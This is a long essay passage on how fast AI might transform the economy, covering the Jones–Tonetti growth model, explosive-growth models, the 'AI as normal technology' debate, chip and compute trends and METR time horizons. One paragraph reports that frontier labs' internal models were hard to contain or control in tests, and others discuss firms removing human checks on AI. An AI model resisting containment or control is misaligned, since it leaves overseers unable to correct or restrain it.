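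The formula also holds the rest of the economy fixed, so the office workers whom AI replaces do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were just as good at them, twice as many people would be doing those tasks. In the same model, GDP would then rise by about 48 percent with σ = 0.3, and would double with σ = 0.5. Accountants need time to retrain as electricians, so the true figure would start near the formula's lower figure and rise as people retrained. Jones and Tonetti's longer-term simulations do let workers move between tasks.

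The 2 percent figure for software needs a similar qualification because it covers only what software does now. If free software took over the work of lawyers or travel agents, their tasks would count as automated too, and s would be larger.

### Cheap computers and steady growth

Computing is the best test of this reasoning so far, because no other important input has become so much cheaper. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but, as Jones points out, nobody is 100 million times more productive. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and computers did not change that. In the Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay wonders how many people would have predicted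 this in 1970 if they had known how cheap computing would become.

Jones's explanation starts from the share of income that goes to computers. In American private business, information technology's share of value added rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Firms use far more computing than they did in 2000, but its price has fallen faster than their use has grown.

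An input's share of income also determines how much its improvement adds to growth. If computers improve by 20 percent a year and account for 4.3 percent of income, they add about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth. At a share of 3.0 percent, the same improvement adds only 0.6 points. Computing power can therefore keep growing exponentially while its contribution to growth shrinks. To raise growth, computers would have to take over new tasks fast enough to increase their share of income.

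This suggests a way to tell whether a singularity is approaching. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests based on economic data. If computers were becoming able to replace other inputs, then capital, and information technology in particular, should earn a rising share of income, and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In the figures that Jones and Tonetti use, capital's share of income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, but information technology's share fell and growth did not accelerate. The data on information technology were released in December 2024, before much of the recent spending on AI data centres, so the test of information technology's share is the one most worth repeating.

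### Two simulations of the future

For their simulations, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines much more than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks. Output rises, which pays for more research. This feedback runs through the whole economy, unlike the narrower loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

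The first simulation assumes that AI continues the historical pattern of American private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 percent richer than they would have been without any acceleration.

The second simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income per person becomes infinite before 2060 unless some necessary tasks always need people. The simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so the 40 years the process takes matter more than the dates. If the whole economy did not start behaving like the computer industry until 2027, income would become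 infinite in the 2060s.

The singularity in this model arises in the same way as the one in Solomonoff's argument about computer speed. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a number they call Φ. In a simplified version of the model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power Φ − 1. At Φ = 1, growth stays constant. Above 1, growth accelerates, and if it starts at a rate g, output becomes infinite after a time of

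1/((Φ − 1) · g).

The second simulation has Φ = 2.06 and g = 4.2 percent, which gives about 23 years. The full simulation takes longer because weak links slow the early stages. The first simulation has Φ = 0.95, just below the threshold, so growth does not explode. It rises towards 19 percent a year, at which output doubles every four years, but so slowly that hardly anything changes this century.

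In both simulations, long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually do the last few tasks. If they do, machines can produce more machines without human labor, and growth explodes. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. This is the long-run result of Baumol's cost disease. In the first simulation, growth looks the same in both cases for 75 years, so growth statistics would give no early warning of an explosion.

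Jones says that growth could explode, "but slowly!" The second simulation is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion that takes months. In it, people are more than seven times as rich by 2050 as they would have been on the old trend, and growth averages about 13 percent a year in the 2040s. No large economy at the technological frontier has grown that fast for long. The model therefore supports a prolonged transition only if machines improve roughly as they have in the past. Jones also warns that harm could come sooner than the benefits, because someone can do great harm by using AI to damage a single link, such as the financial system, before AI has automated the rest of the chain.

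### How far the inputs can be trusted

Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary, and the results have changed considerably between versions. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarizes a talk they gave in February, in which machines improve 5 percent a year faster than people and explosive growth arrives after 75 years. In Jones's slides from May, the fast simulation reaches 13 percent growth by 2040 instead of nearly 10, and by 2050 people are more than 23 times as rich as on the old trend.

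The value of σ is one source of uncertainty. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. The estimate from one review of many such studies is 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because capital can also replace labour through the automation of more tasks. But these studies cover machines that could do only some kinds of work, and firms and households may find ways around a scarce task when it becomes expensive enough. For example, a builder short of electricians can buy factory-made walls with the wiring already inside.

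The falling income share of computers is weaker evidence for a low σ than it seems. Suppose computers had done the same tasks since 2000, and the amount of computing had grown a thousandfold relative to output. A fall in their share from 4.3 to 3.0 percent would then imply a σ of about 0.95. A value of 0.3 fits only if computers also took over many new tasks, which kept their share from falling much further. That probably happened, but we cannot separate the two effects using the income share alone.

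Jones and Tonetti also give a rough formula for Φ:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ))/G.

Here h is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and G is the initial growth rate of total output. Their historical values are 0.5, 1.7 and 3 percent, which make Φ about 1. If σ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the rest stay the same, Φ rises to 1.3, enough for an explosion even on historical trends. But if growth starts at 2 percent, that explosion is about 170 years away. Raising x to 4 percent, as in the computer industry, increases Φ to about 2 and makes the explosion happen much sooner.

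The automation rate x is also the least reliable number. Jones and Tonetti got it from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which listed tasks that were essential to each industry both in 1950 and today, then estimated how much of each task machines did in various years. They call this their "heroic measurement" and have not yet repeated it to see how much the answers vary. When they halve the automation rate, the lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the main historical finding almost disappears. The lists also leave out tasks people have started doing since 1950, so they may exaggerate how much of today's work machines do.

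Other economists using similar methods disagree even about the next decade. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the data behind that estimate and arrived at 0.7 points a year.

### Objections from people who expect faster growth

Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds the model a reasonable account of past growth but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy. He notes that there is nothing particularly "AI" about it and that a growth economist would have recognized its basic parts ten years ago. He was writing about an earlier draft, in which output was only 4 percent higher by 2040. The fast simulation in the March version partly answers this complaint,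 but it imitates AI by making every industry resemble the computer industry.

One of Coey's objections is that in the model a new idea improves machines across all tasks at once, while real companies would aim their research at the tasks holding them back, since improving those would be worth the most. But companies had the same incentive throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti studied, so the historical automation rate already reflects it. The objection is stronger if AI makes research abundant, because companies could then work on bottlenecks that were never worth a human engineer's time.

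Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia describe another way this could happen in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026). In their model, machines learn from data they produce as they work. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data. Automation keeps spreading, and this outweighs the Baumol effect.

Coey also suggests treating AI as a new kind of worker, which he thinks it is already becoming in software engineering. His version of the model would include digital labour alongside human labour and machines, and firms could increase it just by investing in AI. Jones and Tonetti already allow machines to replace people completely in any task, so calling some of those machines workers would change nothing by itself. The distinction would matter if digital workers could do tasks that other machines cannot, or if their number grew much faster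 than the stock of ordinary machines. Both seem likely for office work. But the earlier formula already assumed an infinite supply of such workers, and most of the economy's remaining tasks still limited output.

A more damaging objection is that people may get better at the tasks they keep. The faster they improve, the less those tasks hold back everything else. In the model, a better computer never makes a person better at a human task, but Coey points out that people often work with AI rather than being replaced by it. An electrician who gets a diagnosis from an AI may finish twice as many jobs in a day while still doing all the wiring. Jones and Tonetti chose the figure of 0.5 percent a year for human improvement "via introspection", to be consistent with low historical estimates. By their formula, even 1 percent a year would push the historical simulation over the threshold for explosive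 growth, though the explosion would still be centuries away.

### Robots and other candidates for the last weak link

The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks the dispute is mostly about when machines will be able to do all necessary work. Once no weak link depends on human labour, the scarcity of human workers stops mattering, whatever σ is. He expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade, and annual growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. He notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have had much effect on them. According to the blog Future Economist, Jones said after a lecture that technologists had been right about AI's development over the last few years, though he thought they might overlook obstacles to deploying it.

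Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Most of these jobs are physical as well as mental. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, makes the same point about an economic model by Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually does all necessary work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are often hard for machines, while the reverse holds for chess and mathematics.

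In Bara's example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. If computing power grows by 22 percent a year, AI can take over the cognitive work in about 12 years but the physical work only after 92. If computing power doubled every year instead, those times would fall to about 3 and 27 years. The ten-million ratio is a rough guess, and better robot software could shrink it. The example makes a long gap between office work and physical work plausible, but it is not evidence for any particular length.

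The last weak link might also be people's need to check AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the remaining 1 percent, essential human oversight, would prevent a singularity. In the model, this is true if people can never hand over the checking. But they could choose to, and a company whose competitors check less carefully would be under pressure to check less too.

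### Models with explosive growth

Some economists start from the case in which AI can replace workers everywhere. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review many such models. In the simplest one,

Y = A·K + B·L,

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Output no longer needs workers. Even without new ideas, reinvesting the machines' output makes their number grow exponentially. If research also keeps raising A, growth accelerates without limit. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone may not be.

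They also consider the objection that land and natural resources would run short. These now earn less than 5 percent of income, with no clear upward trend. In a model where land earns a fixed 5 percent, it prevents infinite output but still allows very fast growth. The steady growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by 1 − a, where a is the share of income going to things that people can accumulate. Today this is mainly capital, which earns about one-third of income, so progress of 1 percent a year gives growth of 1.5 percent. If machines replaced labour, a would be 95 percent and the same progress would give growth of 20 percent a year.

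Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). In standard models, ideas benefit everyone who uses them, so doubling both workers and machines more than doubles output once the extra researchers' discoveries are included. Growth has not exploded in modern times because richer societies do not automatically have more people. If they could turn their extra output into AI workers, they would have more researchers, more ideas and still more output. The research organisation Epoch AI built a larger model along these lines, *GATE* (2025), in which spending on chips and AI research leads to the automation of work, and the resulting growth leads to more spending on AI.

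None of this contradicts Jones and Tonetti, whose model also produces explosive growth once machines do every task. The explosive models mainly show what follows from full automation, and are less informative about when it will come. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to challenging Jones and Tonetti directly. It models several research sectors whose discoveries help one another. Better AI software speeds up research on chips, for example, and better chips speed up research on software. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

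The contrast with Jones and Tonetti's 40 years comes partly from this stronger feedback, which is absent from their model because it has only one kind of idea, and partly from the starting assumption that AI has fully automated software research. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but Jones and Tonetti doubt that it will. The results of both models depend on how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks, which theory alone cannot predict.

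Jones and Tonetti take that speed from history, in which automation was delayed for two reasons. Some tasks stayed with people because no machine could do them at a reasonable cost. Others stayed with people for years after a cheaper machine existed, because firms had not bought it or had not reorganised their work around it. The model assumes that firms switch as soon as a machine is cheaper, so it treats all of the delay as the first kind. If much of it was the second kind, better AI would speed up automation less than the model implies.

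## The argument that adoption sets the pace, and the replies

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute centres on the delay in adopting useful machines. They argue that every stage from invention to diffusion has a speed limit, so new methods can arrive within months and still take decades to transform the economy. They call this their median outcome and give no probabilities.

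In his slides on the essay, Narayanan lists the limits on the pace of change. Researchers herd into the same few approaches. Products work in demonstrations but not reliably enough in daily use. Users have to learn what a new tool is good for, and dangerous uses need testing first. Finally, organisations, laws and norms have to change, and they change slowest.

Some readers took this as a prediction that AI would stop improving. Interest in the essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that one disappointing product is no evidence for their view, because many of the limits lie outside the AI systems. For example, an AI that improves its own design does not make a hospital's approval committee meet more often. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough should not count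 against their view either.

### From test scores to useful work

The essay extends its criticism of benchmarks from the bar exam to coding, where even good benchmarks leave out much of real software engineering because their designers need public data and answers that a computer can mark. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in general, the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the complicated work that professionals do. They conclude that AI researchers consistently overestimate how useful their systems are.

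*AI 2027* accepts part of this. In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI might match or beat human experts on practically every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028, but disagreed about what that would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. *AI 2027* expects a smaller gap between benchmark scores and usefulness. It also regards a few benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, as important evidence about when AI will automate its own development.

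Their reply is strongest for AI research, where much of the work does resemble a benchmark. A researcher can often run the code and see within hours whether a model has improved, while a lawyer may wait two years to learn whether an argument worked.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) responds that even AI research includes a lot of work without a clear score. Kapoor and his co-authors see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is better evidence than a benchmark score, since the reviewers judged whole pieces of research. But it is a single early result in a fast-moving field, and Kapoor and his co-authors plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

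### Learning from use

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the pace of deployment to limit the pace of invention. They argue that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each improvement let them drive in slightly harder conditions, which produced the data for the next improvement.

*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay from the blog Second Thoughts, contrasts this with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Waymo could not develop its self-driving cars that way. Some of them once crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another incessantly, a fault that is hard to foresee in a laboratory. Much of what an AI would need to know about a workplace is either a trade secret or something employees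 know but have never written down. Gaining new knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experimenting on people, and societies limit how fast that can go.

People who expect a sharp transition reply that programming is more like chess than driving, because an AI could become superb at it in the laboratory. They add that the training could also give it general skills, such as planning a long project, that would let it learn other jobs with little feedback. Reed's objection, that automated researchers would still need varied real problems to practise on, applies here too. Nobody has yet shown how far skill at programming carries over to other jobs.

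The comparison with cars has another weakness. Waymo had to build and deploy a fleet before it could learn anything from use, whereas a chatbot company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such releases are nearly instant, but they distinguish having access to a tool from using it well. They note that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. But even 1 percent of hundreds of millions is millions of people, enough to expose many faults quickly. Feedback should therefore come much faster than it does for cars wherever users can recognise a mistake at once, though it will still be slow where the mistake shows up months later, as with a misjudged treatment or a badly drafted contract.

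### Safety rules and Utah's prescriptions

The essay's main example of how safety limits adoption is a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experiences like this make people cautious, so adoption in high-stakes fields lags decades behind innovation.

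Statistics about AI use in such fields can mislead. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices discourage doctors from handing decisions over to AI.

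Utah has begun to let AI make some of those decisions. In October 2026 it started a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician has to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and check only a weekly sample from then on. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

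This is the step-by-step deployment that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but the steps depend on the number of patients rather than on elapsed time. A service with five new patients a day would reach the last stage in a little over three months, and one with fifty a day in ten days. Getting permission for riskier drugs will probably take much longer, since acne creams are among the safest things a doctor prescribes. But Utah has already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, although renewing a prescription is easier than deciding on one.

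*Lab vs. Life* suggests that competition could weaken the safety limit. Start-ups, countries with little regulation, or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could adopt AI first and take business from more careful competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that regulation is only one source of caution. Customers avoid products that fail, companies fear lawsuits, and an AI that nobody controls properly makes too many mistakes to be worth using. They therefore expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

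They concede that companies will always be tempted to remove the human checks. In *AI 2027*, people quickly do so. The Utah pilot makes both outcomes easy to imagine, because regulators required careful supervision but also planned to withdraw it gradually. If the AI performs well, a physician will review only a sample of its prescriptions, and the cost of human checking will no longer grow in proportion to the number of patients.

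Kapoor and colleagues no longer treat all such limits as desirable. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. If AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will become the bottleneck, and they ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by replacing some testing with computer simulation. The forecast therefore depends partly on policy, because the more such reforms succeed, the less time the transition will take.

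### AI as a new employee

Firms usually have to reorganise around a new general-purpose technology before they can benefit much from it, as factories did for electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of the economy is already computerised. AI often speeds up tasks that were not slowing the work down, because earlier software had already made them quick. In law and scientific research, some of the gain may also cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many motions, the court has more to read and the case may take longer.

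The most important reply is that firms may eventually need to reorganise very little to use AI. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings to get the most from electric motors, but using AI might become more like hiring an accountant, which requires no such change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this argument, which it traces to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Highly capable systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve problems with their own deployment. A firm could then give an AI a login, a manager and some work, and let it learn how the firm operates.

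AI was still some way from this when the journalist Derek Thompson wrote about the essay. He quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI could not yet do any 2022 job from beginning to end without supervision, "not even translator or customer support associate." Employees can also be held accountable, which has little to do with ability. They can sign for a decision, lose a licence or go to prison, and many procedures in banks and hospitals depend on somebody being able to do so. An AI that worked like an excellent accountant would still need a human accountant to sign the audit, at least until the law changed. But one person could sign for many AI accountants if the rules allowed it.

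Narayanan and Kapoor largely grant the point about ability. The joint statement describes "strong AGI" as something like "humans in the cloud", AI systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. This is close to human-level AI but somewhat stricter, because the standard is top humans. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI. They expect people to switch to other tasks as AI takes over some, and industries to hand over work gradually as they come to trust the systems. Both also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

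This concession makes the slow forecast depend on the second premise of the slow view. Narayanan and Kapoor can say that adoption sets the pace regardless of laboratory progress only because they think strong AGI cannot be developed in a laboratory. In their view, whether a system counts as AGI depends on its environment as well as its design, so developers could reach AGI only through long experience in the real world. *AI 2027* expects strong AGI to follow soon after AI automates AI research. It also suggests that AI would probably stop behaving like a normal technology somewhat earlier, for example if it matched top humans at most jobs well before it matched them at all jobs.

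The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects do not show that AI is a normal technology, because effects that arrive gradually at first may still end in something unprecedented. But it concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. A reader could therefore reject the word "normal" and still accept most of their economic forecast.

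### New firms and slow ones

Even if large organisations cannot change quickly, new ones might replace them. A company that starts with AI in every job has no old software to connect and no departments to merge. If it can sell the same service for half the price, its competitors will have to adapt or shrink.

Being small does not by itself help a firm adopt AI. Small and medium-sized enterprises employ 60 percent of the world's workers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and many of these firms lack the technical expertise, computing infrastructure or money to install AI. But most of them are existing firms, such as restaurants and family-owned workshops, and the argument is about new ones. Coding assistants took one to four years to become widespread among software developers, according to the same report. New firms can move that fast in software because they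 need little more than computers and customers. A new hospital or electricity company would also need buildings, licences and the public's trust.

The pressure on established firms also depends on how much better AI gets than people. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will greatly surpass people in relatively few tasks. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that elections depend so much on chance that good human forecasters using simple tools already predict them nearly as well as possible.

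The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason for evolution to have made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that by human ability they meant what people can do with their tools, including AI, so better AI will also improve the people it competes with. That seems right for the comparison they propose, but it does not help slow firms much, because rivals that are only as good but much cheaper can take their market without any superhuman forecasting.

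### Weaker AI reaches large firms first

Another argument for gradual change does not depend on obstacles. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that weaker ones had already changed.

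Christiano wrote about AI in general, but his argument is easy to apply to large firms. They have the money, data and technical staff to use each new generation of AI before most others can. With each generation they automate a little more, and their employees, suppliers and competitors adjust. When the first human-level system appears, its owner faces rivals that already use something nearly as good. The owner gains an advantage, perhaps a valuable one, but does not take over the market.

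The argument works only if slightly weaker AI has slightly smaller effects, and in many jobs that may not be true. A taxi that can drive itself for 95 percent of every trip still needs a driver, so the taxi company saves no wages until the car can drive the last 5 percent. If many jobs have a threshold like this, firms might buy improving AI for years, change little, and then replace many workers at about the same time. The weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model have a similar effect, because most of the gain comes when machines do the last few tasks.

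Steps can also follow one another too quickly for anyone to adjust. Christiano expected years, not decades, between AI that could raise economic growth to something like 50 percent a year and AI that could double output in a year. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, Alexander compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous, though "you still wouldn’t want to ski down it." Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to get from 20 percent of human jobs to all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. A firm that takes two years to replace its accounting software would hardly have finished one adjustment before it needed the next. Christiano's argument therefore gives good reason to expect warning signs, but much less reason to expect a transition that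 lasts decades.

Early deployment can even speed up the later steps. When large firms pay for AI, developers can spend the money on chips and build better AI, as in Epoch AI's GATE model. But this loop also makes slow adoption matter more than either side usually allows. If large firms bought little, developers would depend on investors to pay for their data centres, and investors might lose patience. Slow adoption would then hold back computing power as well as AI's effects on society.

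### AI companies as their own first customers

The companies that build a new AI system can use it before any other large firm. They do not need to turn it into a product, negotiate a contract or convince a cautious customer. They already have engineers who know how to use it, and they use it on the kind of task AI does best. Almost every delay in Narayanan and Kapoor's account is shorter inside an AI company. The joint statement notes that OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly plan to automate their own jobs as fast as possible.

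Alexander considers this feedback one of the main points in dispute, and he was surprised that the original essay barely mentioned it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2025 that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the outside bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. They added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did achieve self-improvement.

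By 2026 that qualification had become more prominent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct and useful "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one that self-improvement might cause. He still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also observed that programmers and AI researchers had faced the question of how to adapt to AI before the lawyers and journalists he had been writing about. In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL, a research organisation whose first agenda item is measuring progress towards self-improvement. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities does. Their position is now easier to test than it was in 2025, and less certain.

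Christiano's argument requires rivals to have something nearly as good, which is a particular problem with AI companies because they may not sell rivals their best systems. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

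Such a gap makes little difference today, but it would matter much more if AI improved faster. A company's internal systems might be six months ahead of what its customers can buy. If software doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the internal software is about 2.5 times as efficient. If automated research made progress ten times faster, the same six months would contain about 13 doublings, and the internal software would be roughly 10,000 times as efficient.

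Withholding a model also delays its effects on the rest of the economy. Hospitals and banks cannot reorganise around a system they have no access to, so most of its benefits have to wait. In that sense, caution at the AI companies supports a slower transition. But it also removes the small steps through which firms, workers and regulators were expected to adjust, so a later release could bring several years of progress at once. A company might also never sell its withheld systems and instead use them to compete directly in other industries.

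Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about whether self-improvement would produce rapid gains, but they agree that rapid gains in secret would be dangerous. Both sides want companies to disclose what their latest systems can do, how well safety measures work and what has gone wrong. Outsiders could then see how far internal systems had pulled ahead of released ones before the difference showed up in the economy.

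## Measurements of computing power and of what AI can do

Outsiders usually cannot test an AI company's secret models, but they can estimate how many chips the industry buys. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. At that rate, the chips sold in one year provide about 1.5 times as much computing power as all earlier ones combined.

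Growth was even faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, when the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip. It may have slowed a little more since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The record for the largest single data centre has risen faster than total sales, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Larger sites make larger training runs possible, but the record is a poor guide to the total because it also rises when a company puts more of its chips in one place.

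Much of the growth comes from spending more money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Five more years of growth at that rate would take it past $600 billion. Kurzweil's forecast relied mainly on computing getting cheaper, which can continue while budgets stay the same. Growth that relies on bigger budgets ends when investors stop paying for it. In June 2026, Epoch calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on savings to keep increasing their spending.

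### Longer lead times

Epoch also expects growth to slow because larger projects have longer lead times, which it defines as the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it. A company that needs a few hundred chips can rent them within days, but one that needs tens of millions may have to wait for somebody to build a chip factory.

| Main constraint | Investment in computing | Lead time |
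|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

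Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to a project's lead time. Investors do not know whether a much larger system will pay for itself, so they are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase at once. Epoch expects them to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see how much the resulting product earns, and then decide about the next one. As lead times grow, investors wait longer for each result, and the delays add up. OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 if its stock of computing power kept growing 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

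Investors may order the next data centre before the current one is finished, especially if early sales look good. Builders can also move faster than usual. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Epoch concedes that the extra delay for each tenfold increase could be as short as four months. So far, chip sales show no clear sign of the slowdown Epoch predicted.

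The argument is more convincing for chip factories, which nobody yet knows how to build in a few months. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the equivalent of one to two million H100s in 2024, and an investment of $300 billion might require tens or hundreds of millions. But even Epoch's slower path is fast by ordinary standards. Going from $15 billion of computing in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2035 means growth of about 50 percent a year, not counting any increase in the amount of computing a dollar buys.

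### Chips and algorithms

Better algorithms let a company get more out of the same chips. Anthropic sometimes calls such improvements "compute multipliers", because a method that trains an equally good model with half the computation has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) multiplies computing power by the gains from better algorithms to get "effective compute", a rough measure of how much a company can put into its next model.

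Suppose a company's largest training runs use five times as much computing power each year as the year before. Epoch thought companies could keep up that pace for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, one of the estimates for initial training that Cunningham and colleagues cite, effective compute grows 12.5-fold a year. If algorithms double in efficiency every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, it grows about 32-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in computing power accounts for nearly two-thirds of the growth in the first case and a little under half in the second.

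If chip supply slowed, much of the progress would therefore continue at first. The slowdown could still delay improvements in algorithms later, because researchers need computing power to test new ones. Better algorithms are also harder for outsiders to measure than chips, since companies keep many of them secret and there are no quarterly sales figures for them.

### How METR measures time horizons

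Effective compute matters only for what it lets AI do, and the best-known measure of that is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

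The horizon measures difficulty, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes people two hours. An AI can also be unreliable on tasks shorter than its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

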